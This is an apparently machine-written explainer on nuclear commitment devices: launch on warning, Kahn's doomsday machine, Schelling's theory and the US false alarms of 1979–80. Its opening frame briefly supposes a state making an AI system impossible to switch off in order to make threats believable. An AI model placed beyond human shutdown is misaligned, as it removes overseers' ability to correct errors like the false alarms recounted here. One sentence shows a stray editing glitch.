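# Launch on warning, the Soviet Perimeter system and AI: do states give up the power to stop in order to deter?

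## How can giving up the power to stop make a threat believable?

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make the act not worth doing. It was the main idea behind American nuclear strategy in the Cold War, and nuclear-armed states still depend on it. A threat deters only if it is credible, meaning that the other side believes the threatener would carry it out. Nuclear threats can be hard to believe because a government that carried one out might well destroy itself. In the 1950s the American economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a state can sometimes make a threat more believable by making itself unable to back down.

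Writers on nuclear strategy often cite two Cold War arrangements as examples of giving up the power to stop in order to make a threat believable. The United States prepared for launch on warning, which meant launching its missiles after sensors reported an attack but before the first warhead landed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders by rocket if an attack had destroyed or cut off the leadership. The same reasoning could in principle apply to AI, if a state came to think that its threats would be more believable once nobody could switch an AI system off.

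Scholars disagree about whether governments have ever given up the power to stop in order to make a threat believable. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book *Untied Hands*, argues that they avoid doing so because leaders dread being dragged into the wrong war and want to keep a way out. He is arguing against a theory that most of his colleagues accept.

### Why retaliation is hard to believe in

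A country cannot deter a nuclear attack with weapons that the attack would destroy. It needs second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. Air Force Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 article on the work of the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, argued that a deterrent consists of whatever a country would have left after the first blow. An attacker can try to prevent retaliation by striking the missiles and bombers, or by decapitation, which means killing or cutting off the leaders who could order it.

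Even if a country's weapons and leaders survive an attack, the leaders must still want to fire back. By then the threat has failed to deter the attack. Retaliating restores nothing and may bring more warheads down on whatever is still standing. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, singled out this type of threat, made only for its effect beforehand by someone who would never gain from carrying it out. An attacker who thinks this through may conclude that a sensible victim will hold back.

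A threat is harder to believe when it is meant to protect another country. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether the United States would fire its missiles to defend France.

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the victim doesn't retaliate, loses 100 if it does, and gets zero by not attacking. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at p, its expected gain from attacking is 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. That is above zero only when p is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. In this example, then, the threat can deter even if retaliation is far from certain. An attacker who puts the chance at one in five already expects to lose by attacking, and making retaliation certain would only increase the expected loss.

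The attacker estimates the chance that the victim will be able to retaliate and the chance that it will choose to. If the attacker puts each at 30%, the combined chance is 9%, just under the threshold, and it attacks. Raising either one to 40% makes the combined chance 12%, which is enough to deter it. A system that gets launch orders through after a decapitation strike can therefore strengthen deterrence while leaving everyone free to decline to retaliate, and the effect on the attacker's estimate is the same as if leaders had bound themselves. So evidence that a system made retaliation more likely is not by itself evidence that its builders meant to give up the power to stop.

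The payoff of zero for leaving things alone also assumes peacetime, and a threat that is enough to deter then may not be enough in a crisis. Schelling compared a crisis to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night, each afraid that the other will shoot out of fear. If the attacker thinks a blow is coming anyway and expects to lose 50 by waiting, it will strike whenever p is below 6 in 11, about 55%.

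### Binding oneself

A bargainer can get his way by making one of his own options worse. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling said this idea struck him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to get it for $16,000. If the buyer just announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the seller knows he would go higher. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

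Schelling also pointed out that the seller can find the third person and offer a modest sum to call off the bet. A commitment of this kind is weaker the easier it is to reach someone who can undo it, and the same is true of a launch system with an override that only three generals know about.

Armies have long burned the bridges behind them so that an advancing enemy could no longer count on their running away. Chiang Kai-shek put many of his best troops on Quemoy, an island he could hardly evacuate under fire, which more or less obliged him and the Americans to defend it. Schelling described what these moves have in common with a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance". Before a collision, there is often a period when only one party can still turn aside. The law blames that party for the collision, while in strategy it is the one that has to give way.

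In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Schelling's driver goes so fast that he cannot stop. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave a more famous version in his 1965 book *On Escalation*, which the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* quotes. His skilful player gets in drunk, wearing very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is at speed. Kahn added that this works only if the other driver is watching and is not throwing out his own wheel at the same moment. Schelling had worried about the same problem in bargaining, where two people might each post a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, leaving both committed and without a deal.

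Giving up control can protect people as well as help them make threats. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm. Robbers have little reason to threaten someone who cannot open the vault or turn off the alarm.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides these manoeuvres into tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they back down, such as the anger of voters who heard the promise. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilising troops, that is gone whether or not they back down. Both can show that a government is serious, but money already spent does not stop it from conceding later. In Fearon's model, leaders who tie hands do better on average but also run a greater risk of war.

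Branislav Slantchev, another political scientist, objects that military moves usually spend money and bind the government at the same time. Sending an army to a border, for example, is expensive and also makes retreat harder. The hardware alone doesn't show whether a government was binding itself or only spending money. A fleet of missile submarines is very expensive but leaves its owner free not to fire.

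### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's second idea requires less than total commitment to nuclear war. He thought that a threat that one *may* retaliate is usually weak, because it admits that the choice is still open, and the enemy can guess how one will choose. But such a threat can work when the outcome is partly out of the threatener's control. If we are in a boat together, you won't believe me when I say I will tip it over and drown us both, but you may take the danger seriously if I start rocking it, because it could then tip over without my choosing it.

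The pure form of such a threat is a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner sets it going, tells the enemy the odds that it will start a total war on any given day, and shows that nothing will stop it until the enemy complies. No one ever has to choose war. Schelling observed that the more automatic the mechanism is, the less reason the enemy has to hold out and test the owner's nerve.

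A crisis already has some of the box's properties, so no government needs to build it. Schelling's list of what can go wrong includes false alarms, faulty communications, panic, delegated authority, and who happens to be in the room. He pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom, where a person may fall despite every effort not to. In the worked example, a 10% chance of things getting out of hand would stop the attacker even if the attacker were sure that no leader would deliberately retaliate.

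Schelling argued that keeping the enemy guessing works only if the uncertainty lies in events that the leader does not fully control. If the enemy has to guess only what the leader prefers, it may well guess correctly that the leader would rather not carry out the threat, which then looks like a bluff.

In *Brinkmanship* (2025), a later chapter of the same book, Reiter denies that states do this. He finds that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and that in the few exceptions nobody deliberately ran the risk to make a commitment credible. The rarity alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each of the three crises he examines (Berlin, the Taiwan Straits and Cuba) had carried a 5% risk of war, the chance of getting through all three would still have been 86%. Schelling had made much the same point about a man who survives one round of Russian roulette.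 Reiter's stronger evidence is in the case histories, where he finds that leaders worked to control the risks.

### The doomsday machine

Kahn took the logic of commitment to its extreme, largely to show what was wrong with it. In *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine reprint of pages from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, he imagined a device deep underground, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function is to destroy all human life. A computer connected to it would monitor hundreds of sensors around the United States and set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Coding errors aside, this seemed to Kahn something like the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would be killing himself and his whole population.

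Kahn opposed the machine mainly because humans would not control it. If it failed to deter, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no human making the final decision. He did not think a manual trigger would make the idea acceptable, because no government would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. The Soviets might also find the machine more provoking than anything short of an attack, and would rush to build their own. If each machine enforced a published list of forbidden acts, the first item on each list would probably be a ban on the other side's machine. Kahn expected most decision-makers to accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodate the other side to the point of surrender, rather than buy such a machine.

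A Hudson Institute paper on Kahn gives the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. It is hard to see how any device could be both inexorable and controllable, and I suspect — no: 

the two exclude each other almost by definition. Kahn also described a milder cousin, the Homicide Pact Machine, which makes a failure of deterrence mean automatic mutual destruction by the two sides' ordinary weapons. It has many of the same faults in a less extreme form, and it worried him precisely because some people had stopped finding it bizarre.

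Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) mocked the doomsday machine. Schelling advised on the script, according to Reiter. The title character admires the device because its automatic process "rules out human meddling", but the Soviets have built it without telling anyone. The India Forum (2025) recalls that a secret doomsday machine has no deterrent value.

### What a commitment device needs

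A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it costly or impossible for its maker to go back on a threat or promise. Schelling's and Kahn's arguments give three conditions that it has to meet if it is to deter without causing the disaster itself:

1. It must be irreversible.
2. The rival must know of it, and know that it is irreversible.
3. It must trigger only on the forbidden act.

Making a threat irreversible is hard because, once it has failed to deter, both sides want to stop it from being carried out. The device must therefore work even if its maker and its maker's enemy both try to stop it. Talk is not enough, because the speaker can still change his mind. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling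 allowed that such a statement might frighten somebody, but he doubted that Washington should rely on one.

Proving to a rival that a government can't stop its own system is also difficult. Revealing the design to show that there is no override may also show the rival how to disable it.

Schelling advised choosing a trigger that leaves as little room for judgement as possible, and tying the threat to visible deeds instead of intentions. But a visible deed is only a proxy for the act a state wants to deter. Kahn's computer counts explosions, and the count does not show who sent the bombs or whether anyone meant to. A human officer might work that out, but relying on the officer's judgement creates the loophole a rival would hope for. Schelling added that the Soviets would have to understand the consequences and be in control of themselves. If a leader cannot restrain his own commanders, they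 may set off the machine without his having decided anything.

### What a false trigger costs

A second set of invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose that an automatic system cuts the yearly chance of an enemy attack from 1.0% to 0.4%, and that launching by mistake is as bad as being attacked. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 1.0% without the system, and 0.4% plus the system's yearly rate of false triggers with it. Automation reduces the chance of catastrophe only if that rate is below 0.6%, or about one false trigger in 167 years.

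The calculation assumes that the old, manual arrangement never launches by mistake, or that the 0.6% counts only the extra errors. It also assumes that the chances are small enough to add and stay the same from year to year, and that the fall to 0.4% already accounts for any rival that strikes first out of fear of the machine. Different assumptions would give a different limit. For example, if a mistaken launch is twice as bad as an attack, the tolerable rate halves to 0.3%.

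A state that is already fairly safe has little to gain from such a machine. If the yearly chance of attack is 0.1%, even a machine that prevented every attack could be allowed only one error in a thousand years. Nobody could confirm such a low error rate by watching the machine run. If the permitted rate were 0.6% a year, a machine with double that rate would have about a 62% chance of running for 40 years without a false trigger, and its owners would probably think it was working well.

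### Declining, cancelling and recalling

"The power to stop" covers three abilities. Leaders may be able to decline to retaliate, to cancel a response already under way before any weapon is launched, or to recall or destroy weapons after launch. A bomber can turn round on a radioed order, while a ballistic missile needs a built-in means of destroying it in flight.

Schelling's argument is about the power to decline to respond. An attacker wants to know whether the victim will respond at all, and leaders who can still refuse have not bound themselves, however fast their missiles fly afterwards. Cancelling and recalling matter more for accidents, because they let people correct a false trigger. But keeping these two powers for emergencies would weaken the threat even if leaders gave up declining, because the rival knows that a leader who can call back missiles after a false alarm can also call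 them back after a real attack.

Launch on warning leaves a president less time to decide, but the president must still give the order and can decline to. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), which used surveys to test whether automated threats are more believable, nevertheless counts launch-on-warning policies among the ways leaders tie their hands.

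## How much time did launch on warning leave an American president?

A Soviet missile took about 30 minutes to fly from its silo to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the American coast took far less. To launch on warning, officers had to detect the attack, judge that it was real, reach the president, get a decision and send the order to the launch crews before the first warhead landed. That left the president between about 20 minutes and no time at all to decide, depending on where the attack came from and whose figures one accepts.

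### From detection to launch

In the early 1960s the United States deployed the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. About ten years later it added the Defense Support Program satellites, which detect the heat of burning rocket motors. The satellites raised the notice to between 25 and 30 minutes, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. A separate system gave only three to seven minutes' notice of missiles launched from submarines off the coast.

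*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the warning system should detect an attack. Satellites would pick up the launches first. Radars would then detect the missiles, within minutes for those from submarines and several minutes later for those from Soviet silos. The designers wanted the two sensors to rely on different physical effects, so that a natural heat source that caused a false alarm on a satellite would not also cause one on a radar.

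Most of this data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's staff analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Data from the satellites and the main coastal radars also went straight to all four posts, so officers outside NORAD could check its analysis.

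Officers assessed a warning in up to three telephone conferences. In a Missile Display Conference, the duty officers at the four posts compared their information. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. The president joined only at the last stage, the Missile Attack Conference. Nobody had ever convened one by October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater reported.

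If the president decided to launch, the order went out as a coded message to the missile crews, who had to decode it, check that it was authentic and carry it out.

### A time budget

In 1961 Senator John Stennis asked the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, whether 15 minutes' warning was enough. McNamara said Strategic Air Command could launch all its alert bombers and many of its Atlas missiles in that time. Burr (2001) doubts this in *Launch on Warning*, because an Atlas could launch quickly only if its crew had already fuelled it. Early liquid-fuelled missiles could take up to 15 minutes to launch, which would have used up the whole warning.

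The solid-fuelled Minuteman, which SAC began to deploy in 1962, removed that delay. The Secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that the first twenty, once on normal alert, could all be launched in thirty seconds. From then on, people and procedures took up most of the launch time, and estimates of it differ widely.

Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas estimated that launch on warning left the president 15 minutes, in a report that the National Security Archive (2019) later published. Decoding and transmitting the launch command took four minutes, and the crews then needed another 11 to receive, decode, authenticate and execute it. The analysts found the 11 minutes surprising, since six had once been enough. Air Force doctrine had lengthened the interval so that no crew would try to launch until all the crews were ready.

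Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a well-informed critic of launch on warning, told the archive that the analysts were wrong and that launching took three minutes at most. The archive suggests that 11 minutes may have been the standard in the late 1960s. In a 1975 report, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, estimated that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. This fits Blair's recollection fairly well if getting the message to the crews took a few minutes more. Seven minutes is probably the best single figure for the mid-1970s.

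Subtracting each estimate from the warning time gives what was left for assessing the warning, holding the conferences and deciding.

| Time from decision to launch | Left from 15 minutes' warning | Left from 30 minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas: 15 minutes | none | 15 minutes |
| RAND: 7 minutes | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Blair: 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 27 minutes |

An officer who briefed a government advisory committee in the early 1970s spoke of "about 20 minutes in there when the President might decide to launch on warning", which is near the top of this range.

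The times in the last column are too long, though, because they apply only if a president acted on the satellites alone. If officers waited for the early-warning radars to confirm the attack, about 15 minutes of flight remained. The launch took seven of those, which left eight for both the conferences and the president's decision. Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s and later ran the CIA, gave a similar figure, writing that a president had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation.

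Missiles launched from submarines left much less time. In a mid-1981 Pentagon study of an attack on American forces already on high alert, the first strikes hit the American command network only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine-launched missile broke the surface. The study concluded that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, get a decision and send the orders in that time. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff history described in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012), high-altitude explosions could also disrupt communications and cut the warning to as little as seven minutes, which is about what the launch alone required.

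The same history cites a 1978 finding by the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, that a president in Washington during an attack could command the forces until a warhead killed him or try to escape, "but not both".

### What the president could still stop

The president kept the power to decline, however short the time. American missiles launched only if someone ordered it, so if the president hesitated or could not be reached, the effect was the same as declining to launch on warning. In the 3.5-minute attack, the president would have lost the chance to launch on warning, and the United States would have had to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survived.

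Under launch on warning, a president could still decline to launch but lacked the time to make that decision well. In a 1978 study for President Carter, Pentagon staff objected to the policy for this reason. They accepted that a president "could decide to retaliate in a few minutes" but thought that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They were discussing launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs defined in the same way as launch on warning. The president and all his potential successors would need to know the warning systems thoroughly, and if communications with the president failed, the decision would have to pass very quickly to someone else who was properly briefed. A separate review of nuclear targeting warned against forcing a president into a "use or lose" choice while he still had other options.

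A president could cancel a launch only until the crews had received the order and acted on it. That took up to 15 minutes on the McDonnell Douglas figures and about three on Blair's. Faster procedures gave a president longer to think before ordering a launch but less time to take the order back. The 11-minute interval may have been inconvenient for planners, but a correction from NORAD during it could still have come in time to stop a launch.

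A president's ability to call back an attack depended on the weapon. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a SAC procedure for bombers called Positive Control. On warning, the aircraft could take off and circle at set points near the Arctic, but they would continue to their targets only if they received a further order. A false alarm would use up fuel and cause some anxiety. Burr notes that missiles had no equivalent, and nobody could recall a Minuteman once it had left its silo.

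The Planning Board of the National Security Council prepared papers for the president's senior advisers. In July 1960, before the new radars were fully working, it thought it "questionable" whether American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system. The board doubted that these radars or their successors would be reliable enough, and it preferred a network of bomb alarms that would report actual nuclear explosions on American soil. Relying on the alarms would have meant giving up launch on warning and waiting for the first warheads to land, but it would have made it nearly certain that an attack was real.

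Governments continued to treat bombers and missiles differently. President Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning required the armed forces to be ready to launch "our recallable bomber forces" on warning of a Soviet attack, but its wording on missiles was much more cautious.

### How often the warnings were wrong

The sensors gave false warnings from the start. In October 1960 an early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack.

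In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, a defence analyst on the National Security Council staff, wrote a paper to help Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, argue against launch on warning. Some senators had proposed it as an alternative to building missile defences, and the White House wanted to call the idea "dangerous and irresponsible". Lynn reported that half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar, which bounces radio signals off the upper atmosphere, were false. He expected the new satellite to be more reliable, with perhaps one false alarm a year.

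Analysts at McDonnell Douglas were more confident, calling the chance of a false alarm from any one system negligible and the chance that two different kinds of sensor would report the same false attack at once "infinitesimal". They may have been right about the sensors, but the two most serious American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in the computers and communication lines that the sensors fed, while the satellites and radars were working normally.

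Seven minutes after a Threat Assessment Conference began on 21 June 1978, NORAD traced the alarm to a computer error in a radar that tracks missiles near the end of their flight. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that nobody had taken the alarm very seriously because the radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, so a real attack would already have shown up elsewhere. Odom's notes cover several of these alarms.

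At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, two days after a launch-under-attack option entered the American war plan, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. In a memo to Brzezinski, Odom wrote that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

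According to Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, the duty officer decided against raising the alarm further because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Waiting to see whether a warhead lands is an excellent test of a warning, but launch on warning rules it out.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a software test got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed a mass raid that included over 200 missiles from submarines. SAC and the Pentagon saw the same display. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without him on board.

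The defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote Carter a memorandum on how officers caught the error, and Odom (1979) advised in *NORAD False Alarm* that the president should have a chance to read it. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies that a real attack would not have produced. The satellites showed none of the launches on NORAD's display, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. The conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes, and Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

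According to the National Security Archive, records released later show that NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an "Attack Was Underway". This is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown was reassuring a president about a system for which he was responsible, so his figure may be optimistic.

In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The launches were real, so officers could not have dismissed them by checking a second sensor and had to work out where the missiles were going. They ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, when they had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

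At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon then received false reports too, with different numbers of missiles.

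The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. On 6 June, while they were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, the error happened again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

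Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes on 3 June. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different figures. But the formal Threat Assessment Conference did not end until about half an hour after the first false report. A president with three to seven minutes to decide would have had to rely on the officers' early judgement.

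In Gates's account of one of these nights, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to call back with confirmation, and Odom called again and put the number at 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no attack.

The archive's 2012 collection places this on 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. June looks more likely because the hour matches the alarm that Hart and Goldwater timed at 2:26 a.m., and a chip turning zeros into twos could produce a number like 2,200. However, Gates also blames a military exercise tape, which was part of the November incident, so he or Brzezinski may have confused the two. On either date, Brzezinski was using some of the president's few minutes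 to check the warning. If it had been real, Carter would have had very little time left when his telephone rang.

### What the checking was worth

In the invented example in the first section, an automatic system was worth having only if its chance of launching by mistake was below 0.6% a year, or about once in 167 years. Lynn expected one false alarm a year from the satellite alone. To stay within that limit, whoever checked the alarms would have to recognize at least 166 of every 167 as false.

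There were more alarms than that. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four of the 147 led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none reached the president. Four in 18 months is between two and three a year, and at that rate the checkers could be allowed to get only about one in 440 wrong.

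They judged all four alarms correctly, but four successes are weak evidence that they could meet such a standard. Officers who misjudged one alarm in ten would still have had a 66% chance of getting four in a row right.

SAC's engine starts better show what the checking contributed. Until June 1980 the duty officer at SAC had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on *any* indication of a missile attack, a rule that a machine could have followed. A single faulty chip triggered this rule twice in four days. The mistake did little harm because the crews could switch their engines off again, but nobody could have undone a missile launch made under the same rule. SAC afterwards told its duty officers that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors.

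A computer could do some of that comparing. A program that launched only when both satellites and radars showed an attack would not have launched on 9 November or on either day in June, provided it read the sensors directly and not NORAD's faulty output. The officers could also notice problems that nobody had planned for, such as numbers that made no sense or two command posts whose screens showed different attacks.

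Brown told Carter that another malfunction might well cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" meant there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this far too confident, because officials might have been more nervous if relations with Moscow had been very tense or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same moment. During such a test, the sensors would have shown real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason to disbelieve the display. Officers took five to seven minutes to resolve the alarms of June 1978 and March 1980, and about six minutes, by Brown's account, to resolve the one in November 1979. A submarine attack on the command network might have left them 3.5 minutes.

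## Did Washington want to be bound, or only to keep Moscow guessing?

During the 1960s and 1970s, American officials built the means to launch on warning, left the decision to the president and, for the most part, tried to keep Moscow from working out what he would decide. A government that wanted to bind itself would have announced that its missiles would fly as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, and given its rival some proof that no president could hold them back. No American administration did this. Officials also argued about whether to have the option at all, and its supporters did not all want it for the same reason.

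### Saving missiles, hitting targets and deterring

The oldest reason for launch on warning was to save the missiles. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower on science, told him that sensors able to detect Soviet launches would give the United States time to fire its own missiles "before they are destroyed". By 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command were worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads in the air over the Minuteman fields to trap the missiles in their silos. According to the National Security Archive, the planners thought a "fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable".

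Planners also wanted to reach certain targets quickly. In the 1960s the Air Force aimed Minuteman chiefly at about 600 "time-urgent" targets, such as Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, which it hoped to destroy before the Soviets could use them. But by the time the United States had warning of a missile attack, some Soviet silos would already be empty. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987*, the physicist said that the side striking second does not know which silos are still full, and that he expected the Soviets to have set their remaining missiles to launch as soon as the American reply was on its way. A quick American launch might therefore catch bombers on the ground but few missiles in their silos.

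Both of these purposes require actually launching the missiles. Deterrence, the remaining motive, requires only that a Soviet planner cannot count on finding them in their silos. Most of the officials who defended launch on warning in writing relied on this argument.

### Building the capability without promising to use it

Harold Brown, then president of Caltech and a member of the American team at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), told Henry Kissinger in 1970 that the Soviets could threaten the Minuteman silos if they fitted several accurate warheads to each of their large SS-9 missiles. An American ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning, he argued, would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Brown conceded that launching on warning was not a "sure tactic", and he recommended the capability without necessarily supporting a doctrine of using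 it.

Frank Perez, an intelligence official at the State Department, reasoned similarly soon afterwards. He thought the Soviets would be able to see that the United States could get its Minutemen "off the ground in time", which could deter them from striking first. He also thought the capability would give a president an alternative to riding out the attack: firing 200 to 300 missiles at military targets away from cities, which he hoped would limit the escalation. The Archive doubts that an attack on that scale would have limited anything. Perez was recommending launch on warning as an extra option for the president, whereas a commitment device takes options away. He added that he was "not advocating" the adoption of launch on warning.

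In 1975 Carl Builder and his colleagues at RAND advised the Air Force to develop the ability to launch its missiles under attack "so that no adversary would dare assume" that the United States could not do it. They also advised against announcing the policy, because opponents would fight it as dangerous. They did not want the missile force's survival to depend on "such an awesome commitment", and thought the missiles were not important enough to require one. They wanted the president to have better information than a satellite warning alone, and asked whether he should wait for confirmed reports that warheads had exploded on American soil.

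Garwin made the public case a few years later in "Launch Under Attack to Redress Minuteman Vulnerability?", published in the journal *International Security* in 1979/80. According to the Archive, he saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence. Deterring an attack is easy to confuse with saving the missiles, the aim in the article's title, because an attacker who expects the missiles to be launched before they can be hit has less reason to attack them.

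### Why others wanted nothing to do with it

Schelling had explained how binding oneself can work, but he did not want missiles that had to be fired in a hurry. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 magazine article, he called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match" in a fireworks factory when the warning lights start flashing. He wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to react at once to an accident or a false alarm.

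The same year, Gerard Smith, head of policy planning at the State Department, saw a contradiction in what NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, wanted from a missile force in Europe. Norstad wanted it to be able to react within two to five minutes of a warning, but he had also stressed that it should be able to survive an attack. Smith asked why a force that could survive needed to react instantly.

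Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, preferred protecting the missiles, and buying more if necessary, to launching them on warning. In a meeting in the early 1960s, General Bernard Schriever argued for a new warning satellite because it would make launch on warning possible. According to a witness quoted by Burr, McNamara was "furious" and said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. In August 1962 he refused to deploy the satellite, partly because stronger silos had made early warning less important. His views may have been less settled than this account suggests, since the witness was recalling the meeting later and McNamara had assured a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes' warning was enough to launch many of the missiles. However, he still opposed launch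 on warning long after he left the Pentagon.

Paul Nitze, another member of the SALT delegation, was one of the more hawkish officials of the Cold War, and he called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a "time of intense crisis". He worried about false alarms, but he saw only two alternatives if the Minuteman silos became vulnerable. The United States could acquire the ability to strike first, or it could give up land-based missiles and move entirely to submarines. Nitze thought Washington might "be forced" into launch on warning.

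K. Wayne Smith, who directed program analysis for the National Security Council, objected to Brown's proposal for a different reason. He thought the posture might lead either side to act too soon in a crisis. That danger would remain even if the sensors worked perfectly, because a government that expects its rival to fire at the first warning may decide to fire earlier itself.

### What officials let Moscow believe

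When launch on warning came up in the SALT talks in April 1970, the Americans tried to reassure the Soviets. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that new warning systems would let a government launch its silo-based missiles before the enemy's struck. Gerard Smith, by then head of the American delegation, asked whether anyone should fire missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals". He admitted privately that Soviet uncertainty about American plans could have "some deterrent value" and might even help in the negotiations, but he thought it more dangerous for Moscow to misunderstand those plans. On 19 May he quoted to the Soviets the defence secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration or Congress would ever adopt a launch-on-warning strategy.

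American diplomats disowned launch on warning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington wanted to be bound. A state that gives up the power to stop in order to deter needs its opponent to know that it has done so. But the diplomats' reassurance may not have worked. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the Soviet side, told an American general that as a military man he should know the answer to Smith's question, and later suggested that American manuals assumed launch on warning. If Ogarkov believed that, Moscow already had reason to worry about launch on warning, despite what the diplomats said.

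Five years later, President Ford's advisers wanted to say less. On 22 December, they were briefed on how many American missiles would survive a surprise attack (National Security Council, 1975). Kissinger, now secretary of state, objected that the CIA's figures assumed the United States would not launch on warning. He argued that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev could not safely assume that and would be "foolhardy in the extreme" to attack.

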